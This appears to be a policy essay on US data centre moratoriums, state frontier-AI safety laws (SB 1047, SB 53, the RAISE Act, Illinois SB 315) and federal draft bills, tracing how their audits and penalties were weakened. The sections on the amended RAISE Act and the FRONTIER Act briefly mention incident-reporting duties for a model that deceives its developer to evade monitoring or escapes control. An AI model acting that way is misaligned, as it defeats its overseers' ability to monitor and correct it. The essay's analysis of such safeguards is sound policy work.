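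The direct remedy for higher utility bills is a rule about who pays. New York's legislature passed one in June 2026, in the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The text published by the New York State Senate would put large data centres in their own price category and charge them for every upgrade, administrative expense and price increase that serving them causes. A town can't do this because it doesn't set the utility's prices, but it can refuse a permit, which may be why so many towns did. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban dropped sharply when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

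### New York's pause, as written

New York has two versions of a statewide data center moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, and it took effect at once. That month, Quartz (2026) reported that her office had called the legislature's bill complicated and said it would take time to work through. The bill was still unsigned in early December, when many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

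| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental approvals | All approvals from the state environmental department |
| How long | Until the state finishes an impact study | One year |
| Projects under way | Exempt if the state had accepted the application as complete | Exempt if construction has begun; renewals and modifications also exempt |
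| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care | Research at facilities controlled by a public research institution |
| Local permits | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The order's duration is less clear than the headlines suggested. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the press release promised a pause of up to one year, but the order sets no deadline for the study that would end it. The bill's pause would last 12 months, but its impact report could take 18, so the state could resume issuing permits six months before it received the report's recommendations.

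Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) adds that a project of any size can go ahead with local permission alone if it needs no discretionary state approval. The order does count facilities on adjoining sites as a single data centre, so a developer can't avoid the pause by dividing a 90-megawatt campus into two 45-megawatt buildings.

Both measures address how data centres affect their surroundings. In *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, King (2026) quotes Hochul as saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill". The order's study covers energy, water, air, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the bill's report would also cover farmland, electronic waste and public subsidies. Neither the study nor the report would examine the models that companies train in the data centres.

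The order's research exemption could protect the activity that most concerns people worried about frontier AI. The order covers a building that hosts ordinary websites, but a company that used a building only to develop its next model could try to argue that its work was exempt research. Nobody appears to have tested this argument, and a regulator might well reject it. The bill's narrower exemption for public institutions would not allow it.

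### From a refused permit to a smaller training run

A local ban would slow the training of frontier models only if all of the following were true:

1. The company would have used the site for training.
2. It cannot soon build the same capacity somewhere else.
3. It cannot make up the loss from buildings that it already uses.

Most data centres do work unrelated to frontier AI, such as running websites, storing company records and streaming video. Even in an AI data centre, the chips that train a model can usually also run it for customers. The permit covers a building and its electricity supply, so a planning official has no reason to ask how the chips are split between training and serving customers, and a company can change the split afterwards.

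A size limit does exclude the largest clusters. Suppose that each H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and use the speed estimated earlier, about 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A building just below the common limit of 25 megawatts could then hold:

- 25,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 18,000 chips
- 18,000 × 3 × 10^14 = 5.4 × 10^18 operations per second together
- 10^25 ÷ (5.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.9 million seconds, or about 21 days, to pass the European threshold
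- 10^26 ÷ (5.4 × 10^18) ≈ 19 million seconds, or about 214 days, to pass the revoked American one

A run ten times larger again would take nearly six years, which no company would accept. A limit like this in every possible location would therefore prevent companies from doing the biggest runs in a single building. But newer chips do more work with the same power, and companies can divide a run between sites.

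Most places have no such limit. Training doesn't need to happen near customers, so a company can choose a site for its land and power. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* advises developers to consider whether to relocate their facilities. This is a law firm's advice to its clients and doesn't show that any project has moved, but one would expect a move to start with such advice. The Trump administration is also helping companies build, including on former uranium enrichment sites, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.

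The bans also do little about existing capacity. New York's bill would exempt any data centre that had started construction, and would let operators renew and modify the permits they hold. Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts, with 600 serving customers and 400 training models, and a town refuses a further 200 that it wanted for training. The company could still start its training run on schedule by moving 200 megawatts away from customers, who would get slower answers or higher prices. It might delay the run instead, since customers bring in money, but the town would have no say in that decision.

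On this reasoning, one local ban probably has no measurable effect on frontier training. Forty bans might cause some delay and expense, and New York's statewide pause might cause more. None of these measures makes an already trained model safer.

### The case for blocking buildings anyway

Supporters of these bans can reasonably reply that each one makes it harder to find the next site, and bans are spreading. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* counts more than 100 local moratoriums across the country and more than 300 bills on data centres in over 30 states in 2026. If few towns were willing to host data centres, companies could no longer easily avoid a ban by building elsewhere.

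The companies' own plans suggest that computing power is a bottleneck. Ballotpedia describes a $15 billion campus in Wisconsin, planned for OpenAI and Oracle, that would need about 3.5 gigawatts, or 140 times the 25-megawatt limit. Losing a site like that would be a serious setback. In New York, requests to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the grid were waiting in May 2026. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so much of that capacity might never have been built. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted projects at $10 billion.

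Delay could also be valuable in itself, because tests for dangerous abilities are immature and legislators work slowly. But it would help only if someone used the time. If Congress spent an eight-month delay creating an evaluation regime, the next model would arrive under better rules. Otherwise, the same model would arrive eight months later, possibly trained with better methods that need less computation. Restrictions on new sites also favour the companies that already have the most capacity, and safety researchers need chips too.

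The stronger argument concerns political leverage. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* concedes that city restrictions lack the force of state or national ones, but sees them as a sign of opposition that could influence far more than local elections. Politicians have certainly noticed:

- Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium on construction until the state had passed new legislation, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).
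- Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in the same state after making data centres a central part of his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers".
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause on construction, and legislators in more than 10 states introduced their own, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June.
- After the November results Senator Ed Markey warned technology executives to expect a great many subpoenas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

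Public support for restricting data centres has not always produced laws. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, but the campaign for a state constitutional amendment to ban those above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July. In Maine, the governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April.

Most of the rules won so far also address local problems. PBS reports that states are trying to make data centres pay for their own electricity, limit their use of water, disclose more about their operations and win community support. This is roughly what Leicht's point about incentives predicts, since legislators are giving these voters what they asked for. The Sanders moratorium, which includes a clause on chip exports, is a partial exception, but it has not become law.

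In September, Hallum (2026) reported in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* that the governor had announced transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data centre developers and operators. Such requirements would suit companies that train models much better than owners of buildings, and New York already has a law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act. If reporters and voters think of rules on buildings and rules on models as data centre rules, politicians may be able to use public support for regulating data centres to pass technical measures. They may also be able to pass a rule about buildings and take credit for regulating models.

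### Huq's argument for going beyond the local

Huq thinks the local opposition has found a real problem that no town can solve. He argues that worries about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies come from one business strategy. A few firms are borrowing heavily to build computing capacity and can recover the cost only by selling AI on an enormous scale. Since he doubts that AI will raise productivity enough, he expects the firms to sell it mainly as a cheap replacement for office workers.

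He foresees harm whether or not the strategy works. If it works, income will move from workers to the owners of capital. Most democracies tax capital more lightly than labour, so governments will have less money to help the people who lose their jobs. If it fails, he expects the firms to demand a rescue like that of 2008 and 2009, because the stock market, and therefore pensions, depend so heavily on them. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise but is still exposed to both outcomes. He therefore wants the opposition to go beyond the local, with states and cities using the options they have now as steps towards national regulation, which is currently blocked.

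Huq's argument defends the campaigns against the charge of misdirection, because he sees the buildings as the physical form of the strategy he objects to. It also shows how much the aims of the strategy's opponents differ. Huq is concerned with who gains and who pays, and he admits that voters probably perceive the dilemma "only weakly". A government could tax AI profits heavily, protect pensions and make data centres pay for the grid, and still have no test for whether a new model can help to make a biological weapon. Safety specialists could make an argument with the same structure, since a risk created by a few firms operating across many states also needs a rule at a level where those firms can't avoid it, but they would need a different rule.

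### A human in the cab

Job protections raise the same problem. California's AB 2286, from 2024, would have required a trained human operator inside any self-driving vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, backed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it, as he had a very similar bill the year before, saying the state's regulators already had the authority they needed. State rules at the time barred companies from testing driverless vehicles that heavy, so the bill would have limited what regulators could permit later.

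The bill was well aimed at protecting truck drivers' jobs, because a company that must still pay for someone in the cab saves much less by automating the driving. The Minnesota driver who told the Associated Press that he feared losing his work to self-driving trucks would have got nearly what he wanted if he had lived in California. Supporters also presented the bill as a road safety measure. Judging its effect on safety requires evidence on whether a person who has watched a machine drive for six hours can take over in time.

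The bill would have had almost no effect on frontier development. It covered vehicles on roads, whatever software was driving them, and did not apply to companies training general-purpose models. It also would not have helped translators or accountants whose employers bought access to those models.

California's SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, came closer to office work. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The bill would have protected a warehouse worker from being fired solely by a scoring program, but not from a manager who decided that a machine could do the job. Its definition of an automated system also covered fairly simple statistical software, so the bill had little to do with how capable or dangerous a model was. Rules that make employers report layoffs caused by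 automation, such as the question New York added to its layoff notices, are even less related to the risks of frontier models.

A much broader job protection could affect frontier development by reducing AI companies' income. If Huq is right that these companies must sell AI as a substitute for office workers, a national rule that made replacing workers slow or expensive would lower their expected sales, and investors might fund fewer chips and smaller training runs. Such a rule would affect development less directly than a compute threshold, and the companies could still sell tools that help workers without replacing them, or sell to customers abroad. It would also do nothing about a dangerous model that a company had already trained.

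## Rules emptied of their force

A rule can aim at the right target, fit it well and still change nothing. Suppose that a city council passes a Clean Kitchens Act after an outbreak of food poisoning. The city could empty the act of its force by three routes:

- weak text, such as a duty to have a hygiene policy that leaves each restaurant to decide what the policy contains
- weak enforcement, such as a strict code with one inspector for 4,000 kitchens
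- later amendment, such as an exemption for restaurants with fewer than 200 seats, passed two years on when few people remember the outbreak

The city would still have a Clean Kitchens Act in every case. A hollowed rule keeps its name and announced purpose but has lost the duties or enforcement that would change behavior. A law can do little without being hollow. For example, an Inspection Disclosure Act that made restaurants post their inspection results in the window would do what its name promised.

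### Edelman, Coffee and Culpepper

Three scholars have explained why rules lose their force, and they disagree about the public's part in it. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that mass publics receive symbols while organised interests receive the substance. Consumers, for example, share an interest but rarely have an organisation that reads regulations, and a forcefully worded law reassures them that somebody has dealt with the problem. The regulated companies deal with the agency all year and seek benefits such as exemptions and lenient interpretations. They can often get these without asking for repeal, because the reassured public has stopped paying attention. Edelman drew on the history of American business regulation, including antitrust, where strongly worded laws had long been lightly enforced.

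*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), by the legal scholar John Coffee, describes a "regulatory sine curve" in finance. Investors are too scattered to organise in normal times, but a crash makes them angry enough that politicians can win votes by regulating banks. Rules tighten, the anger fades, and the banks, which keep lobbying throughout, get the rules loosened again through delays and exemptions. The later history of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 crisis, fits this curve well. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the act's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review listed looser supervision among the causes, along with mismanagement by the bank.

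Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, saw the danger instead in issues that few voters care about, the setting Gormley called board room politics. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers' organisations generally got the rules they wanted as long as few voters cared, because politicians deferred to their expertise and settled matters in informal working groups. That advantage shrank when an issue such as executive pay caught the public's attention.

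These accounts predict different timing. If Edelman is right, a law should be weak in its most important provisions from the day politicians announce it, and the public should then lose interest. On Coffee's curve, rules should loosen later, after a crisis has receded. On Culpepper's account, provisions should disappear whenever few people are watching, including before the law passes.

### Four state laws and a veto

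The technical bills on frontier models allow a test, because legislatures keep successive drafts. Four states' worth of lobbying is not available, but three states have produced five texts worth comparing:

| | Threshold | Outside audits | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100m, and some modified models | Yearly | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Attorney General |
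| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500m revenue | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100m, and some models distilled from them | None | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | None | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m, then $3m | Attorney General, with a new office for reports |
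| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Yearly from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m, then $3m | Attorney General |

*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the two states' provisions side by side. The last row comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose 72-hour deadline is shorter than the 15 days CSIS gives for Illinois.

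Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 rested partly on its compute threshold. CSIS quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test that excludes more companies from its main duties. SB 53 partly answers the objection by letting the state's Department of Technology recommend new definitions to the legislature. Still, the threshold can't have been the whole reason for the veto, and the provisions that SB 53 dropped were the costly ones.

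### When each provision disappeared

| What was lost | Bill | When | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over careless safety practices before any harm or imminent threat; a new state agency | SB 1047 | August 2024 | Committee, during a national argument |
| Everything else | SB 1047 | September 2024 | Public veto |
| Yearly audits; whistleblower protections; penalties tied to computing costs | RAISE Act | March to June 2025 | Amendments before the final vote |
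| Yearly audits; fines of up to $10m; reports of thefts that injure nobody | SB 53 | August and September 2025 | Talks at the end of the session |
| Ban on unsafe releases; fines of up to $30m; reports of thefts that injure nobody | RAISE Act | December 2025 | Private talks between the governor and the sponsors |

SB 1047 had the largest audience by far, with rival polls and celebrities on both sides. It was also the only one of these bills to fail completely. Still, voters could see who had stopped it and could read his reasons.

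Senator Scott Wiener also sponsored SB 53, which lost its provisions less visibly. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give a new auditing profession time to grow. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that an amendment weakened the bill on 29 August and that dozens more changes followed by 5 September. By the time the bill passed, the audit requirement was gone. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the top fine had also fallen, from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly approved the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

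Nobody outside the talks knows who asked for which change. Wiener's communications director said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. His staff declined to answer questions about individual edits, and an exemption in California's records law keeps legislators' correspondence private. The San Francisco Public Press blames industry lobbying. That is plausible, since the changes mostly favoured the companies, but the newspaper's only evidence is the timing and direction of the changes. SB 243, the companion chatbot bill, lost its audit requirement in the same weeks.

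### How New York signed one law and promised another

The RAISE Act's sponsors dropped its audit requirement before the legislature voted on it. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025. It required a yearly independent audit, protected whistleblowers and set penalties of up to 5% of a developer's computing costs, rising to 15%. The Senate's later print, which the legislature passed in June, had none of these provisions, although CSIS and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) both describe the audits as surviving until the final negotiations.

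That text still had considerable force. A developer could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or serious crimes by an AI acting largely alone.

In New York the governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes the following year, and the public need not see those changes until then. Governor Hochul used this procedure in December. She proposed replacing the entire text with something almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The American Prospect reported that her version dropped the release ban, allowed 15 days for reporting and capped penalties at $1 million. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill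 if legislators did not agree, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The sponsors won some of it back. They kept the 72-hour deadline, raised the penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and obtained a new office in the Department of Financial Services, but they lost the release ban. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. In their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors called it "nation-leading" but did not mention the agreement to replace most of the text. Legislators published the replacement on 8 January. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, with enforcement from January 2027.

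Public support was high throughout. The San Francisco Public Press cites polls in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act, and it counted 73 supporting letters among the 79 that legislators received. But few of those supporters could have known what Hochul was negotiating, let alone objected in time.

Industry opponents of the bill campaigned in public and pressed lawmakers in private. The American Innovators Network, a group supported by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning of lost jobs. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks. Both sides also raised campaign money for the governor. Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, helped her raise funds in San Francisco, and a dinner co-hosted by Alex Bores, the bill's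 sponsor in the Assembly, brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election.

The RAISE Act's text changed most when the fewest people could read it. Lobbying doesn't explain everything the governor proposed. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that her rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the act's language to California's. She may have put a high value on having the same rules as California.

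### What the surviving text requires

The amended RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model (the numbers adjusted in training) and can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. The act as passed required the developer to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so the 72 hours may not start until someone has been hurt.

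The San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that the new laws mostly document disasters after they happen is fair for stolen weights and loss of control, but slightly too strong overall. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been injured. The amendments also require developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The definition of catastrophe now includes a model escaping its developer's control, and its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

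The penalties lost far more of their force. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computation to train its frontier models, the maximum for a first violation would have been:

- $50 million under the bill introduced in March 2025
- $10 million under the bill passed in June 2025
- $1 million under the amended act

A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest to which the penalty applies, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. One with annual revenue of $50 billion takes it in about ten minutes. Either company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine, and several violations would bring several fines, but a $1 million penalty gives little reason to delay a profitable release.

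The main remaining duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gluck notes that neither state's law mandates any specific test. A developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" creates almost no legal duty, so a more careful company that promises to "test every model for help with biological weapons and withhold any that fails" faces a greater risk of a penalty.

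AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument also appeals to people who worry about blunt rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) treats the agreement between the two states as more important than their differences. These arguments work better for California's SB 53 than for New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 is named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and does require transparency, so it is closer to the Inspection Disclosure Act than to a hollowed rule. The RAISE Act is at least partly hollow, because New York kept the name Responsible AI Safety and Education Act after removing the one provision that could have kept an unsafe model off the market.

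### Why Illinois kept its audits

Illinois kept the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency requirements, including its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

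Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU centre calls this a weak argument, partly because the audits start a year after the rest of the law. It also admits that the audits are modest, since they check whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. A framework full of phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input" gives an auditor nothing to check.

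Public pressure is an unlikely explanation for the Illinois result, because the bill passed both chambers within sixteen days of gaining its new content, which left very little time for a mass campaign. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill began as a placeholder called "Business-Tech". The first amendment with the new content came on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

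Division within the industry is a better explanation. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so legislators did not hear a united warning from the companies that would have to pay for the audits. Their agreement was recent. OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some liability for mass casualties, while Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The timing may also have helped the bill, since Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington only weeks before.

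Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as a coordinated set in which Illinois supplies the audits. The laws use the same thresholds and require nearly the same framework, so if a company publishes one document for all three states, its auditor will also check the promises it made in California and New York. Illinois can therefore restore some of what the other two states gave up.

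### The automation box on New York's layoff notices

Job losses were a more popular concern than audits. New York responded in March 2025 by adding a checkbox to the notice that larger employers must file before mass layoffs, to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the layoffs. In early 2026 Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies had filed notices since the change, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and that none had ticked the box.

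The count of zero could reflect honest reporting. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce, but he attributed that autumn's layoffs to the company's culture. Layoffs usually have several causes, and Andrew Mamo's point that it is hard to prove someone lost a job to automation applies to employers too.

If automation was a reason for one layoff notice in 20 and every company answered truthfully, the chance that 160 companies would all leave the box empty is 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. If automation was a reason for only one notice in 100, the chance is about 1 in 5. So either automation was very rarely a reason or some employers didn't report it.

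Employers had little incentive to tick the box. Doing so invites a headline about replacing people with machines, while leaving it blank risks almost nothing because the state has no easy way to check. The question could have produced useful evidence on a matter that worries most Americans, at no expense to employers, but it was weak from the start because it depends on companies volunteering an embarrassing answer. Edelman's theory fits this rule well, since it gave workers a sign of concern without placing any new duty on employers beyond a question they could safely answer no.

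### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. Its commitments are voluntary. The name can mislead, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition of AI. A voter who wanted superintelligence banned could easily have concluded from reading about the accord that the government was doing something similar.

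The accord would be a clear example of Edelman's symbols if the White House had not added deadlines on 3 December, a month after the elections. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

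This order of events is awkward, since the companies must hire auditors a month before anyone has to settle the minimum controls that an auditor might check. An auditor could start by examining each company's existing promises, as in Illinois. The accord also differs from the Illinois law in what happens to a company that does nothing:

| | White House Accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Hired by 31 December 2026 | First audits from 2028 |
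| Standard to audit against | Minimum controls due by 31 January 2027 | The law's requirements and the developer's own framework |
| Penalty for having no audit | None in the accord | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |

The accord is faster, covers companies in every state and may produce federal standards that Illinois lacks, but a company can leave it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but it would have to be willing to sue over an agreement the president had celebrated.

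The record on earlier voluntary commitments is not encouraging. Leading companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish and follow safety frameworks. CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well they had done so, giving Anthropic a B− and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. Public embarrassment can still push companies to keep their promises, but only while someone tracks whether they do.

### Support without attention

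The record of these bills supports Culpepper's account best. The provisions listed in the table of losses for SB 53 and the RAISE Act disappeared in committee amendments and private talks, although large majorities supported regulation. Public support protects a provision only if voters hear that it is in danger and legislators expect them to care. Very few people based their vote on AI, even in 2026, so a governor who removed audits from a bill had little to fear from voters.

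SB 1047 is the main evidence on the other side, because it failed despite a large audience. But that audience was mostly specialists, celebrities and technology investors, and the joint poll suggested that ordinary voters weren't firmly committed to their views on the bill. The bill was also defeated, which is different from becoming law in name but losing its contents.

Coffee's theory has had no fair test here, because no AI catastrophe preceded these laws. The RAISE Act also shrank between June 2025 and March 2026, while national interest in AI was rising. Fading attention explains the later history of the Clean Air Act and Dodd-Frank much better than it explains the RAISE Act. Edelman is right about the announcements and the layoff form, but his theory implies that the public would calm down once it had its laws. In autumn 2026, most Americans still wanted AI development to slow down.

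Five texts from three Democratic states, two of which copied from the third, are a small and far from independent sample. The Illinois audit requirement will be a better test, because it is already law and the first audit is not due until 2028. If legislators postpone or narrow it before then, in a session that gets little public attention, Coffee's curve will have begun. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep supporting the requirement, the division within the industry may protect it even without public attention.

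## What public pressure did to the federal frontier AI bills

State bills on frontier models usually lost provisions before governors signed them. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but its members wrote several drafts between the autumn of 2025 and December 2026, as AI went from a specialist subject to a theme of campaign advertising. The main draft became stricter with each version, which is not what we would expect if public attention empties technical rules or makes them cruder. It is harder to say how much of that change the public caused.

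### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget package. When Congress preempts state laws, meaning that it cancels or blocks them, it usually puts federal rules in their place. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that this attempt at preemption would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing".

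The proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws covered laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI but exempted those that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Negotiators cut the ban to five years, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The vote created no safety rule, but it left the states free to write their own. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that without the vote, Illinois would have no audit law and the California and New York laws would have been wiped out before they took effect. She is arguing her party's case, but she is right about the order of events, since all three governors signed their frontier laws after the vote.

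The White House then tried to put the ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it told the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws. A December 2025 executive order called for a single national framework, and in March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill to write the order into law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that House Democrats introduced a bill to protect the states' powers.

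According to Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Blackburn's draft dealt mainly with children's online safety and copyright. After their 99 to 1 defeat, supporters of preemption had reason to offer something in return. Blackburn offered protections that were easy to explain to voters, while the next offer was much more technical.

### Audits in exchange for preemption

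On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the freeze on state laws, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish to collect objections before they introduce a bill. The draft was 269 pages long (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By Bullock's account, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal oversight of frontier developers.

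The oversight went further than state law in two ways. First, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock illustrates the need for this with xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory, general terms. Second, the draft required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed auditor every six months. These auditors, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors check only whether the company kept its promises.

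IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out that no agency could veto a model's release. Bullock found that a developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. If the auditor reported that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons didn't work, the developer might be able to file the report and release the model anyway.

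In exchange, states would have been unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause covered more than the three frontier laws. It would also have blocked a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The Future of Privacy Forum thought that a state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but was less sure about a law that changed how a developer trains one. The clause's reach was uncertain because no earlier preemption law had used that wording.

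Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, meaning states could no longer add their own protections. His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Some in the industry objected to the audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought Congress should not pass it, because the preemption outweighed the benefits.

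### Seven weeks of revision

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a shorter bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, kept the parts of the draft on frontier models and changed many of them:

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no expiry date |
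| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Who needs a licensed assessor | Developers with annual revenue above $500m | Developers with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
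| Whistleblower protection | Limited | None |

The July bill weakened or dropped some of the June draft's provisions. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have needed a licensed assessor under the draft, but under the bill it would need at most a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The bill also dropped the whistleblower section. It made preemption much narrower, but preemption would no longer end after three years.

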